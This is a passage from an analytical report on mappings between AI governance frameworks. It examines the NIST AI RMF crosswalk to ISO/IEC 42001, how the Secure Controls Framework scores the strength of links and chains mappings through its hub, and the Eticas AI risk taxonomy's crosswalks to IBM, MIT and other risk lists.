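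The crosswalk doesn't link Govern 1.6 to clause 4.1, which would have been a better match. Clause 4.1 requires an organisation to consider the intended purpose of the AI systems it develops, provides or uses, and to determine its role in relation to them. It doesn't explicitly require a list of these systems, but an organisation could hardly comply without knowing which ones it has. A second mapper might well have included clause 4.1, and might have left out all five of the resource items. The two mappers would then have had no links in common for this subcategory.

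**Govern 1.7** is about decommissioning AI systems safely. Its only link is to B.6.2.6, on system operation and monitoring. According to AvISO, the corresponding control requires an organisation to define what it needs for ongoing operation, including at least monitoring, repairs, updates and support. The University of Edinburgh lecture *Implementation of 42001* lists the life-cycle controls, from requirements and design to event logging, and none has retirement in its title.

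One defence of this link is that Manage 4.1 of the AI RMF lists decommissioning among the mechanisms in a plan for monitoring a system after deployment, so a mapper might expect to find it under monitoring in the ISO standard as well. Monitoring can also show that a system has become bad enough to retire. In that sense B.6.2.6 "supports" Govern 1.7, though only by helping an organisation decide when to retire a system. A mapper comparing the content of the two elements could just as easily write "no relationship".

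An organisation that meets only the minimum for this control would still lack most of what NIST describes. It would need to work out which other systems depend on the one it is retiring, how to move users to a replacement, what data the law requires it to keep, and where to store the old model in case investigators need it.

**Manage 2.4** covers disengaging or deactivating a system that departs from its intended use. The crosswalk links this outcome to items on intended use, information for users, technical documentation, and responsible design and development. The item on intended use could count as "precedes" under NIST's rules, because people have to know a system's intended use before they can notice a departure from it. The other three could contain a shutdown procedure, since documentation can cover almost anything, but the row doesn't identify a passage containing one. An organisation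 could have all this documentation and still have no working off switch, or nobody with the authority to use it.

Surprisingly, this row omits B.6.2.6 (operation and monitoring), which the crosswalk links to 15 other subcategories, including the one on decommissioning. An organisation most clearly needs monitoring here, to detect a problem.

### Full coverage and what a certificate adds

The crosswalk does very well on coverage, the simplest measure. It covers every AI RMF subcategory. In the other direction, it covers all 38 controls in the ISO annexes and 27 of the 32 numbered requirements in clauses 4 to 10, counting at the lowest level of numbering.

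The rows for Govern 1.6 (AI inventory) and Govern 1.7 (safe decommissioning) show why the first figure is less impressive than it sounds. If every row must contain something, a subject that the standard barely addresses gets a loose link instead of a blank. Someone looking for gaps would see entries in both rows and look no further. Leaving the two rows blank would have helped that reader more than the six links do.

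The blanks on the ISO side are hard to interpret as well. One of the five unlinked requirements is clause 4.2, on understanding the needs and expectations of interested parties, yet Manage 4.2 in the AI RMF mentions regular engagement with interested parties. The missing link could be an oversight, or it could reflect a judgement that determining people's needs isn't the same as engaging with them.

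Nearly three-quarters of the links lead to Annex B, which gives guidance on implementing the controls in Annex A. The numbering matches, so B.4.5 is the guidance for control A.4.5. An organisation seeking certification must consider this guidance when it implements a control, but it can exclude Annex A controls. The crosswalk links 34 of the 72 subcategories only to Annex B and not to any mandatory clause. For those, a customer would need a company's statement of applicability as well as its certificate to see whether the company had included the relevant controls.

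### The same page has much coarser tables

NIST's page also links to crosswalks that work at a much lower level of detail.

| Document matched to the AI RMF | Level of the AI RMF used | Rows | Rows with no link |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, AI management systems | Subcategory | 72 | 0 |
| ISO/IEC 42005, AI impact assessment | Category | 19 | 8 |
| AI Verify, Singapore's AI testing framework | Category | 19 | 0 |
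| ISO/IEC 23894, AI risk management guidance | Function | 4 | 0 |

Coarse rows are easier to defend because a link needs only one good match within the row. In the AI Verify crosswalk, NIST (2023) links Govern 4, on a culture that considers and communicates AI risk, to a range of items labelled "Fairness 7.1 - 7.9". This link would be hard to disprove because a critic would have to show that none of the items relates to such a culture. But a company that wants to reuse evidence would still have to read the whole range to find the relevant items.

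The ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk quickly loses information as its rows are combined into larger ones. Subcategories can be combined into categories, with a category counted as linked to a part of the standard if any of its subcategories is. The table below counts 70 parts of the standard, made up of the 38 controls and the 32 lowest-level clauses.

| Version of the ISO/IEC 42001 table | Possible pairs | Linked pairs | Share linked |
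|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 72 subcategories | 5,040 | 280 | 6% |
| Rolled up to 19 categories | 1,330 | 218 | 16% |
| Rolled up to 4 functions | 280 | 151 | 54% |

The original table links only a small fraction of the possible pairs. At the level of functions, more than half of all pairs are linked, and Govern alone matches 47 of the 70 parts of ISO/IEC 42001, so a user learns very little from seeing that a control corresponds to Govern.

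Rolling up a table also hides disagreement. If a second mapper rejected the link between decommissioning and system monitoring, Govern 1.7 would lose its only match in the original table, which is a serious difference. The table rolled up to functions would stay the same, because two other Govern subcategories also link to B.6.2.6, and the mappers would appear to agree completely. Agreement figures for coarse and detailed tables therefore aren't directly comparable.

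Large rows make it riskier to claim that something has no match, because a single counterexample refutes the claim. In a note to the NIST-hosted ISO/IEC 23894 crosswalk, INCITS, which provided the table, lists clause 6.2, on communication and consultation, as not mapping to the AI RMF. This is doubtful, because the AI RMF includes outcomes on collecting feedback from outsiders, consulting domain experts and communicating incidents to affected communities. The same crosswalk also links Govern to another clause called "Establishing communication and consultation". The mapper may have compared clause 6.2 only with the one-sentence descriptions of the four functions, which don't mention communication.

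The ISO/IEC 42005 table is coarse but leaves more gaps. In *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology*, INCITS puts a dash beside eight of the 19 categories, including all four under Manage. That makes sense, because a standard on assessing impacts need not cover what an organisation does about them afterwards. The dashes show users where they need other guidance, which the ISO/IEC 42001 table never does.

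### What listing by NIST implies

All three mismatched references in the ISO/IEC 42001 table are on the ISO side, which NIST's accuracy condition doesn't cover, so NIST staff could have reviewed the table exactly as described and still missed them.

ISO/IEC 42001 also doesn't seem to meet NIST's condition that the other document be freely available online. Standards Australia, for example, charges 242.18 Australian dollars for its identical edition. NIST may interpret the condition loosely, or may have listed the crosswalk before adopting the condition. Users who want to check a link against the full text will probably have to pay, and some will trust the table instead.

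A crosswalk's presence on NIST's list doesn't mean that anyone maintains it, either. NIST has labelled an early crosswalk to the final draft of ISO/IEC 23894 "superseded" and also lists a revised version from August 2025. The ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk also uses a final draft, but it has no such label and no replacement. The missing label shows only that NIST hasn't listed a newer version.

A recent crosswalk may still use an outdated version of a standard. NIST's list dates the ISO/IEC 42005 crosswalk to August 2025, but the column heading refers to the "DIS", a draft that precedes the final one. The first edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), had come out in May.

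These qualifications tend to get lost when others reuse a table. The page for B.4.5 (*System and computing resources*) on the compliance website myctrl.tools lists Govern 1.6 as a related subcategory and cites the "Microsoft/NIST" crosswalk. This reverses the original link, which runs from the AI inventory to computing resources. The joint label could also lead readers to assume that NIST helped make the link or endorses it, but NIST credits only Microsoft in its own list.

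None of the four crosswalks to ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 42005, ISO/IEC 23894 and AI Verify reports a second independent mapper, a rationale for each row or a measure of agreement. The ISO/IEC 23894 table has notes explaining its notation, and INCITS provides a short statement of purpose in a separate NIST-hosted crosswalk to ISO/IEC 5338 and 5339. The ISO/IEC 42001 and AI Verify tables probably predate NIST's 2024 guidance on documenting relationships, but the ISO/IEC 42005 and ISO/IEC 23894 tables date from August 2025 and could have followed it. More detailed documentation is feasible, since the Secure Controls Framework has published a mapping of ISO/IEC 42001 that records a rationale, a relationship type and a strength score in each row.

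## Strength scores and linked mappings in the Secure Controls Framework

The Secure Controls Framework (SCF) is a hub catalog. Its publisher maps about 60 laws, standards and frameworks, including ISO/IEC 42001, the AI RMF and the EU AI Act, to one set of controls. Users can then relate any two of these documents through the controls they share. For 60 documents, this approach takes 60 mapping tables, whereas mapping every pair directly would take 1,770.

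SCF has used NIST's set theory relationship types since its 2024.1 release, but it assigns NIST's labels for the two documents differently. In an SCF file, the focal document is the outside law or framework, and the reference document is always SCF. "Subset of" therefore means the SCF control contains everything in the outside requirement and more.

Human experts make the links. The publisher contrasts this with mapping by natural language processing on intellectual property grounds, saying that nobody can enforce copyright in an AI-generated mapping. It doesn't compare the accuracy of the two methods. Outsiders can also propose mappings by emailing a completed spreadsheet to the SCF Council, which decides whether to include them in a later release. The spreadsheet asks for a relationship type and a strength score, but written justification is optional, and there is no column for the rationale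 that NIST requires in a set theory mapping. The instructions don't ask for a second person to map the same document independently.

### Scores in the ISO/IEC 42001 file

The Secure Controls Framework (SCF) scores links from 1 to 10, where 1 is a nominal relationship, 5 is moderately strong and 10 is strong. It says a link will realistically score 10 if the two elements are equal or if the outside requirement is a subset of the SCF control. It doesn't explain how a 3 differs from a 4, or a 6 from a 7.

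The rows below come from the Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) ISO 42001:2024* (2026).

| ISO/IEC 42001 element | SCF control | Relationship type | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 AI management system | AAT-01 AI governance | Subset of | 10 |
| 6.1.2 AI risk assessment | RSK-01 Risk management program | Subset of | 10 |
| 6.1.2 AI risk assessment | RSK-04 Risk assessment | Intersects with | 5 |
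| 7.3 Awareness | HRS-03.1 User awareness | Intersects with | 5 |
| 7.3 Awareness | HRS-05.5 Use of mobile devices | Intersects with | 5 |
| 7.4 Communication | AAT-01 AI governance | Subset of | 10 |
| 9.0 Performance evaluation (heading) | None | No relationship | 0 |

Clauses 4 to 10, the mandatory part of the standard, have about 400 links in this file. About 360 are "intersects with", all with a score of 5, and the other 40 or so are "subset of", all with a score of 10. None are "equal" or "superset of". The rationale in every row is "functional", meaning a comparison of results.

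The mapping contains fewer separate judgements than rows, because SCF breaks clauses into their lettered items and often repeats the same links for each one. It links clause 10.2, on correcting failures to meet a requirement, to seven controls, then links each of the clause's ten sub-items to the same seven. These 77 rows make up almost a fifth of the links in clauses 4 to 10.

The file gives readers little information for checking a row they doubt. It omits the text of the standard, which is under copyright, and tells readers to buy a copy. The notes column is nearly empty. Its only explanation in clauses 4 to 10 is a complaint that the climate change requirement in clause 4.1 has nothing to do with cybersecurity. SCF still links that clause to its own control on environmental impact, with a score of 5.

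### How NIST defines the score

The score began as an addition to NIST's OLIR programme. *National Cybersecurity Online Informative References (OLIR) Program* (Barrett, Keller and colleagues, 2020), a draft of the submission guidance, reported that early adopters had found the relationship types too coarse. "Intersects with" didn't show how much two elements overlapped, and "subset of" didn't show how much larger the containing element was. The draft proposed a "strength of relationship" score and asked reviewers whether the phrase captured the idea, whether the score was useful to users, and whether there was a better method.

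NIST kept the strength score, with the same criteria as in the draft. In the 2024 guidance, Barrett and colleagues make it optional but encourage mappers to use it. The score is a whole number from 0 to 10. There is still "no prescribed methodology" for estimating it, so mappers use expert judgement within the limits below.

| Relationship type | NIST's score | SCF's score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10 | 10 |
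| Subset of | 7–9 if much more similar than dissimilar, 4–6 if about as similar as dissimilar, 1–3 if much more dissimilar | 10 |
| Superset of | As for "subset of" | Not fixed |
| Intersects with | As for "subset of" | 5 throughout clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 |
| No relationship | 0 | 0 |

NIST and SCF score "subset of" relationships differently. By NIST's criteria, a narrow requirement inside a very broad control might score 2, because most of the control is unrelated to the requirement. SCF would give the same pair 10. Combining scores from the two sources would therefore mix two different measurements.

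SCF's rule makes sense as a test of whether the control satisfies the whole requirement. NIST's 2020 draft had a separate yes-or-no field for this, called "Fulfilled By". Mappers had to enter "yes" for equal elements and subsets, and "no" for everything else. The 2024 template omits this field. An SCF score of 10 means roughly the same as a "yes" in that field.

The draft also shows why the two questions need separate answers. In one of its examples, three elements of a fictional document relate to a Cybersecurity Framework outcome on coordinating with stakeholders. Each row has a strength of 9, but "Fulfilled By" is "no" because even together the three elements don't contain everything in the outcome. A strength of 9 out of 10 therefore doesn't mean that a company is nearly compliant.

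Barrett and colleagues also limit the score to documents at a similar level of abstraction, and tell mappers to enter "N/A" otherwise. A management system standard and a catalog of security controls are probably close enough to score, but an attack technique and a governance outcome probably aren't.

### What the number adds to the relationship type

In clauses 4 to 10 of the ISO/IEC 42001 file, the strength score adds no information to the relationship label, because every "subset of" mapping scores 10 and every "intersects with" mapping scores 5.

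SCF's rule explains the 10s, but it lets mappers give an "intersects with" link any score on the scale. A score could help most on these rows, because the relationship type alone is so uninformative. Clause 7.3, for example, requires an organisation to make its staff aware of the AI policy and of their part in carrying it out. SCF gives a 5 to the clause's link with its user awareness control, which covers telling users about their roles and responsibilities and is clearly relevant. It also gives a 5 to the link with its mobile device control, which covers the business risks of letting phones and tablets connect to company resources and is barely relevant. Under NIST's criteria, the second link would probably score between 1 and 3, and one of NIST's examples gives an "intersects with" row a 2.

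The scores in the AI RMF file vary slightly more. In the Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AT 100-1* (2026), "intersects with" links under Govern 1 and Govern 2 score 8 when the SCF control is one of three very general ones (publishing security documentation, operations security, or standard operating procedures) and 5 otherwise. The score seems to depend on the SCF control rather than on how well the pair matches.

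This produces some odd rankings. The outcome in Govern 1.3 is that an organisation has processes for deciding how much risk management it needs, based on its risk tolerance. Its link to SCF's control on defining risk tolerance scores 5, but its link to the control on publishing policies and procedures scores 8. In the ISO/IEC 42001 file, the same publishing control scores only 5 against clause 5.2, which requires an AI policy.

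SCF's highest scores tend to go to its vaguest controls, because a broad control is more likely than a specific one to contain a given requirement. RSK-01, on facilitating the implementation of risk management controls, scores 10 against the clause on AI risk assessment. RSK-04, on conducting recurring risk assessments, scores 5 against the same clause, although it is a better place to start looking for relevant evidence.

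Some of the 10s are also doubtful. If clause 7.4 is a subset of AAT-01, any organisation that fully implements AAT-01 has met clause 7.4. But AAT-01 is about policies and practices for AI risk that are in place, transparent and effective. An organisation could have these without determining what it communicates about its AI management system, when, how and to whom, as clause 7.4 requires. A mapper comparing the results of the two requirements should probably have written "intersects with", which would have halved the score.

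A single change of relationship type can therefore move a link from the middle of the scale to the top, and SCF has published both scores for one pair. Govern 1.1, the outcome that an organisation understands, manages and documents legal requirements involving AI, appears in both NIST's AI RMF and its companion, the Generative AI Profile. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AI 600-1* (2025), which maps the profile, links Govern 1.1 to SCF's legal compliance control, CPL-01, as "intersects with", with a score of 5. The March 2026 file for the AI RMF links them as "subset of", with a score of 10, although the wording on both sides is the same. SCF may have revised its judgment between releases, or two people may have mapped the two files. One pair can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a reader shouldn't put much weight on the difference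 between a 5 and a 10.

Other rows have been stable. Clause 4.1 has the same 11 links, relationship types and scores in the Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) ISO 42001:2023* (2024) as in the 2026 file. Between the two versions, SCF reworded several of the controls, mostly by replacing "cybersecurity & data privacy" with "security, compliance and resilience". The files don't show whether anyone checked that the links still held.

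Scores also can't reveal missing links. Control A.5.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 covers the process for assessing the impacts of AI systems. The Secure Controls Framework (SCF) has a control on the same subject, AAT-07.1, which covers impacts on individuals, groups and society. But SCF links A.5.2 only to two change management controls, one on the security impact of proposed changes and one on notifying stakeholders about them. The mapper may have matched on the word "impact". SCF links AAT-07.1 to the next three controls in the annex, so the omission looks like a mistake. A company that relied on the A.5.2 rows alone would collect records of software changes and miss the impact assessments.

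### Averages and cut-offs

Strength scores are ordinal. A higher number means a closer match, but nothing establishes that the step from 1 to 5 is as large as the step from 5 to 10, so averages are hard to interpret. Suppose one requirement has two moderately strong links (5 each) and another has one nominal link (1) and one strong link (10). The averages are 5 and 5.5, so the second requirement looks better matched. If SCF had assigned 6 to "moderately strong", the first average would be 6 and the order would reverse, even though the judgments about the links were the same.

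Averaging can also lower a clause's score when it is mapped more thoroughly. In the ISO/IEC 42001 file, clause 4.4 has a single link, to AAT-01, and an average score of 10. Clause 4.1 has the same link plus ten others that score 5, so its average is about 5.5. An organisation that implements all the SCF controls has at least as much support for clause 4.1 as for clause 4.4, but a dashboard of averages would show clause 4.4 as better supported.

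Counting the requirements whose highest-scoring link meets a cut-off avoids these problems, but the result then depends heavily on the cut-off. In an invented example, a company maps 20 requirements to a catalog and records the highest link score for each. Six score 10, three score 8, eight score 5, one scores 2, and two have no links.

| A requirement counts as covered if its best link scores | Requirements covered | Coverage |
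|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 18 of 20 | 90% |
| 5 or more | 17 of 20 | 85% |
| 8 or more | 9 of 20 | 45% |
| 10 | 6 of 20 | 30% |

The company could truthfully report anything from 30% to 90%. If the six links that scored 10 were all "subset of" links and the company switched to NIST's criteria, none of them could score more than 9, and the last row would fall to zero.

Coverage in the real file depends just as much on the cut-off. All 32 numbered requirements in clauses 4 to 10 have a link that scores 5 or more, so coverage at that cut-off is 100%. Only 16 have a link that scores 10, so coverage falls to 50% if a 10 is required. None of the eight requirements on monitoring, internal audit, management review and improvement has a link that scores 10.

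Even the 50% depends on a few debatable decisions. SCF treats the clause on carrying out AI risk assessments (8.2) as a subset of RSK-01 but doesn't link the next clause, on carrying out AI risk treatment, to RSK-01. It treats the annex's control on having an AI policy as a subset of AAT-01, but not the clause that requires one. If SCF also treated the risk treatment and AI policy clauses as subsets, 18 of the 32 requirements would score 10.

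The Secure Controls Framework's *How do I map AI controls to the NIST AI RMF?* advises organisations to evaluate their coverage of the AI RMF's four functions, and offers controls that the publisher has already mapped. An organisation reporting a coverage figure from that exercise would need to give the cut-off, the level at which it counted requirements, and the publisher whose scale it used.

### Measuring agreement on scores

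Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious. Jacob Cohen's weighted kappa (1968) corrects this by giving larger penalties to wider gaps:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the share of links to which the first mapper gave score $i$ and the second gave score $j$, $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, and $w_{ij}$ is the penalty. The penalty is zero when the scores match and otherwise often the square of their difference. In an invented example, two mappers independently give each of the same 100 "intersects with" links a score of 2, 5 or 8.

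| | Mapper B: 2 | Mapper B: 5 | Mapper B: 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper A: 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Mapper A: 5 | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| Mapper A: 8 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

They give the same score to 70 of the 100 links, and ordinary kappa is 0.42. Weighted kappa with squared penalties is higher, at 0.57, because none of the 30 disagreements is between a 2 and an 8.

The other common choice is the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between links rather than differences between mappers. It works for any number of mappers. Like weighted kappa with squared penalties, it treats the scores as evenly spaced, which is questionable here.

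Whoever runs such a test should calculate agreement separately for "intersects with" links. If the relationship type fixes the score, agreement on the score only repeats agreement on the type. If both mappers gave every "intersects with" link a 5, as SCF does in clauses 4 to 10, weighted kappa would be undefined (zero divided by zero). The mappers would agree perfectly, but the test couldn't show whether either could tell a close match from a loose one.

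SCF's guidance and mapping files include no agreement statistic. SCF could produce one with fairly little effort by asking two of its experts to score the same 100 links independently.

### Linking two frameworks through the hub

A hub's main attraction is that it connects requirements nobody has mapped to each other directly. If requirement A in one document and requirement B in another both link to the same SCF control, A and B may or may not correspond, depending on the relationship types of those links.

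Suppose a hub control covers all computer access. One standard requires two-factor login for administrators, and another requires the company to close the accounts of people who leave. Each requirement is a subset of the hub control, so SCF's rule gives both links a 10, but the two requirements do not overlap. Evidence of two-factor login doesn't show that the company closes former employees' accounts.

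The table below shows what follows from each combination, assuming that both links are correct and use the same rationale.

| A compared with the hub control | B compared with the hub control | What follows about A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | They are equal |
| Equal | Subset of | B is a subset of A |
| Equal | Intersects with | They intersect |
| Subset of | Superset of | A is a subset of B |
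| Superset of | Superset of | They share at least the content of the hub control |
| Subset of | Subset of | Nothing; they may be equal, overlap or share nothing |
| Subset of | Intersects with | They may share nothing |
| Intersects with | Intersects with | Nothing |
| Subset of | No relationship | They share nothing |

A chain of mappings can guarantee some common content only if at least one link is "equal" or "superset of". Neither type appears in the rows for clauses 4 to 10 in the ISO/IEC 42001 file or the rows for Govern 1 and Govern 2 in the AI RMF file. Chaining these rows through SCF therefore can't establish that any requirement in those clauses overlaps with any outcome in Govern 1 or 2. Many do overlap, but users would have to read the texts to find out which.

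Combining the scores doesn't help. In the login example, both links score 10, so their average and minimum are also 10, but the correct score for the derived link is 0.

Broad controls make the problem worse because they connect many provisions. SCF treats Govern 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5 and ISO clauses 6.1.1, 6.1.2, 6.1.3 and 8.2 as subsets of RSK-01. Joining the two sets through RSK-01 produces 12 derived links, each with a strength score of 10 on both sides. One links Govern 1.5, on planning periodic reviews of the risk management process, to clause 6.1.3, on choosing how to treat AI risks, although a company could do either without the other.

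A company can still use the hub as SCF intends. If both requirements really are subsets of a control, a company that implements the whole control has met both, but it has to collect evidence about the full control. Mistakes arise when someone skips that step and files evidence collected for one framework directly against another. The same applies to an ISO/IEC 42001 requirement and an EU AI Act obligation that share an SCF control.

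### Two chained links beside the direct table

Two of the AI RMF rows examined earlier, on AI inventories and decommissioning, illustrate how derived links compare with those in the NIST-hosted crosswalk, but they are far too few to estimate an error rate.

For Govern 1.6, the outcome on inventories of AI systems, the Secure Controls Framework has a much better match than any in the NIST-hosted table. Its control AAT-02 covers developing and maintaining an inventory of AI systems, including third-party systems. The link is "intersects with" and scores 5, the same as the link from Govern 1.6 to a control on identifying critical assets. "Intersects with" is defensible because Govern 1.6 also covers resources for the inventory and AAT-02 doesn't, but under NIST's criteria the score would probably be 7 or more.

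The second half of the chain is weaker. In the ISO/IEC 42001 file, AAT-02 intersects with clause 8.2 on AI risk assessment and with controls A.4.4 and A.4.5. These two controls cover documenting the tools and computing resources that AI systems use. The NIST-hosted table links Govern 1.6 to the annex guidance for five resource controls, including those two. The chain therefore reproduces two of the five direct links and adds clause 8.2.

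The two shared links are some evidence that experts see a connection between resource records and an AI inventory. They don't show whether those records would satisfy Govern 1.6, because the records omit any system the company doesn't know about. SCF's intermediate step makes this easier to notice, because a reader who sees "develop and maintain an inventory" in AAT-02 can ask whether a record of servers counts as one.

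SCF links **Govern 1.7**, on decommissioning AI systems safely, to five controls. One of them, called "Decommissioning", is again a good match. Another is PRM-07, which requires formal change control during software development. In the ISO/IEC 42001 file, PRM-07 intersects with A.3.3, on reporting concerns, A.4.2, on documenting resources, and A.6.2.2, on specifying requirements for AI systems. A program that followed every chain would therefore link safe decommissioning to a process for employees to raise concerns.

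Each half of that chain scores 5, or "moderately strong". The direct table links Govern 1.7 only to guidance on operation and monitoring. That link is weak, but the guidance at least concerns running systems. PRM-07 has some connection to retiring a system, since retirement is a change that someone should control. It may also have some connection to reporting concerns, if a concern leads to a change. These connections involve different parts of PRM-07, so the control gives no reason to link retiring a system to reporting concerns.

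## Mappings between lists of AI risks: the Eticas taxonomy and IBM's AI Risk Atlas

A link between two risks works like a translation. A company that keeps its risk register in one vocabulary can use the link to find tests and safeguards filed under a different name, or to check whether its own list leaves something out. The link can't help the company reuse evidence, as a link between two controls can, because a risk is something that might go wrong rather than a requirement to comply with. If the link is wrong, the company may run the wrong test or drop a risk that it thinks it has already recorded.

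Risks are also harder to separate than controls. Suppose a hospital's AI system learns from poor data and gives a wrong diagnosis, a doctor accepts it without checking, and the patient gets the wrong treatment. Depending on the list, this counts as a data problem, an inaccurate output, misplaced trust or harm to a patient.

Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) find in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* that frameworks organise risk in different ways. Their own taxonomy and the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks from published frameworks, group risks by what can go wrong. IBM's AI Risk Atlas groups them by the stage at which they arise, China's TC260 framework by their source, and the OECD's AI principles by ethical commitment. Entries in lists that are grouped differently will rarely match one to one.

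### Following overreliance through several lists

Overreliance means trusting an AI system more than it deserves. The IBM entries below come from Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk Atlas*, and from IBM's *over or under reliance on ai agents*. The MIT entry comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*

| List | Entry | What else it covers |
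|---|---|---|
| IBM, output risks | Over- or under-reliance | Trusting a model too little |
| IBM, AI agents | Over- or under-reliance on AI agents | Trusting an agent too little |
| MIT, human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use | Emotional dependence, treating AI systems as people, exploitation of trust |
| NIST's Generative AI Profile | Human-AI configuration | Other problems in how people and AI systems interact |
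| Eticas, autonomy and agency | No public entry | The category also includes deskilling and loss of human control |

IBM's entry for output risks and MIT's entry overlap, but neither contains the other, so they intersect under NIST's rules. Only IBM's entry includes people who distrust a model that is right, and only MIT's includes people who become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. A bank worried about staff who approve an AI system's loan decisions without checking them could follow the link from IBM to MIT and find a lot of material about relationships with chatbots.

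IBM's page on hallucination, which is when a model generates false content, also lists the "Overreliance" entry from version 1.1 of OWASP's LLM list as a related risk. The link is reasonable, because a false answer often does harm only when someone believes it. But the remedies differ, because making a model more accurate reduces hallucination and might even make people more inclined to accept the remaining errors.

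MIT's list also splits overreliance across subdomains. According to PromptRiskDB, a third-party site that reproduces MIT's data, the repository lists IBM's entry under "Overreliance and unsafe use" but puts *Overreliance on AI system undermining user autonomy*, a risk from another source, under "Loss of human agency and autonomy". Either placement is defensible, since MIT's definition of overreliance mentions that it can compromise autonomy. But anyone who searches only the overreliance subdomain will miss the second entry.

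### What earns a mark in the Eticas crosswalk

Eticas is a company that sells AI audits. Its taxonomy has 10 categories and 70 subcategories, of which it has published eight categories and 32 subcategories. Galdon Clavell and colleagues map the taxonomy to 18 frameworks in three tiers:

- **Compliance:** seven laws, treaties and assessable standards, including the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents.
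- **Reference:** seven sources of guidance, including the AI RMF, the Generative AI Profile and OWASP's list for agentic applications.
- **Academic:** four research lists and vocabularies, including MIT's repository, IBM's Atlas and AIR 2024, a list of 314 risks taken from regulations and company policies.

The tiers remind readers that a match to a research database doesn't carry the same weight as a match to a law. Each link also has a relation from SKOS, a web standard for vocabularies:

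- **Exact match:** the two entries are interchangeable in a wide range of uses.
- **Close match:** they are similar enough to be interchangeable in some uses.
- **Broad match:** the outside entry is broader than the Eticas entry.
- **Narrow match:** the outside entry is narrower.
- **Related match:** the entries have some other association.

SKOS has no relation for partial overlap. A mapper who would write "intersects with" under NIST's rules has to choose between "close" and "related", and that choice can change the result in Eticas's summary table. In that table, a category gets a C for a framework if at least one of its subcategories has an exact or close match there, an R if the best match is broad, narrow or related, and a dash if there is no match.

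Bias and Fairness is marked C for 12 of the 18 frameworks. A single subcategory, on worse outcomes for protected groups, has close matches in seven of those 12. A C therefore shows that a framework has a good match for some part of the category, which could be a small part.

Some of the close matches also look generous. Galdon Clavell and colleagues closely match that subcategory to the AI Act's ban on social scoring, though they describe the ban as a "narrower anchor". They also closely match it to control A.5.2 of ISO/IEC 42001, on the process for assessing impacts. They avoid calling this second match exact because a harm and an activity are different kinds of thing. That difference is a good argument for calling the match "related", which would change the C for ISO/IEC 42001 to an R unless another subcategory had a close match.

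They don't apply this principle consistently. In their main worked example, they list the leakage of personal data as an exact match for AIUC-1's control on preventing such leakage, IBM's risk of revealing personal information, and MIT's subdomain on privacy. SKOS treats exact matches as transitive, so software can infer that the IBM and MIT entries match exactly too. But MIT's subdomain also covers correctly inferring sensitive information, which a model can do without leaking anything.

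Galdon Clavell and colleagues claim that mapping this risk once "discharges evidence against all seven regimes at the conceptual level", but several of the seven are lists of risks or terms and contain no requirements to meet. The researchers also show how to test for the risk, using published results in which an early version of GPT-4 disclosed email addresses in up to 84% of trials. These results are useful evidence about the model, but they don't show whether the seven links are correct.

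An earlier Eticas file, with links to 14 frameworks, contains some stranger matches. For example, it lists "Automation Bias", from a data privacy vocabulary, as a close match for "Dynamic & Systemic bias". Automation bias is people's tendency to favour a machine's answer, whereas the Eticas entry is about bias growing as AI systems interact with society. People who defer to a biased system may help entrench its bias, so "related" would be a fair label. The mapper may have matched the two only because both names contain the word "bias". In the 2026 paper, Galdon Clavell and colleagues put automation bias in the same unpublished category as overreliance.

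The file also lists NIST's "Harmful Bias & Homogenization" as a close match for the whole Bias & Fairness category, broader than one of the category's three sub-groups, and narrower than the other two. Labels such as "representational dimension" suggest that the mapper sometimes meant only part of NIST's entry. But all these links use the same identifier, so a program can't determine which part the mapper meant.

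### Checking for missing risks

Galdon Clavell and colleagues also checked their taxonomy for missing risks by looking for a counterpart to each of the 12 risk areas in NIST's Generative AI Profile. A table of Eticas categories can't reveal such omissions, because it has no row for a risk that Eticas has overlooked. Seven of the NIST areas had direct coverage, four had partial coverage, and one, intellectual property, was a gap. Coverage is 58% if only direct matches count and 92% if partial ones do too.

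They left most of intellectual property as a gap because they prefer "named gaps over weak matches". This is much more helpful than filling every row, as the NIST-hosted crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001 does. NIST wrote its list without reference to Eticas, so they argue that a good result wouldn't be self-serving. But people from Eticas still decided what counted as direct or partial coverage. The test also covers only the generative AI risks that NIST had identified by July 2024.

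### How far the agentic gap depends on the coding

Agentic AI systems plan and carry out tasks in several steps, often using other software. Galdon Clavell and colleagues conclude that only IBM's Atlas and frameworks built for agents cover the risks of these systems directly. They say this is because most governance frameworks came out before agents were widely used.

| Mark for Agentic AI | Frameworks |
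|---|---|
| C, exact or close match | AIUC-1, the Cloud Security Alliance's agentic profile, OWASP's agentic list, IBM's Atlas, AIR 2024 |
| R, weaker match only | EU AI Act, AI RMF |
| No match | The other 11, including ISO/IEC 42001 and MIT's repository |

AIR 2024 doesn't fit their conclusion, because it is a general list from before 2025 and has a C. Timing doesn't explain all the dashes either. TC260 updated its framework in September 2025, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) expanded that database to more than 1,700 coded risks in December. It would be surprising if none of those risks closely matched a risk from agents.

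Some dashes may be clerical errors. Galdon Clavell and colleagues say they map TC260 to four Eticas categories, but their table shows only three. In the earlier file, the fourth is Environmental Impact, which closely matches a TC260 passage on energy and water use.

The result also depends on where Eticas draws the boundary of its Agentic AI category. According to a note in the earlier file, loss of human control over agents falls under Autonomy and Agency, which overlaps with Agentic AI. Autonomy and Agency is unpublished, so it has no row in the table. If Eticas moved loss of control into Agentic AI, that category might get a C because of the AI Act's human oversight requirements.

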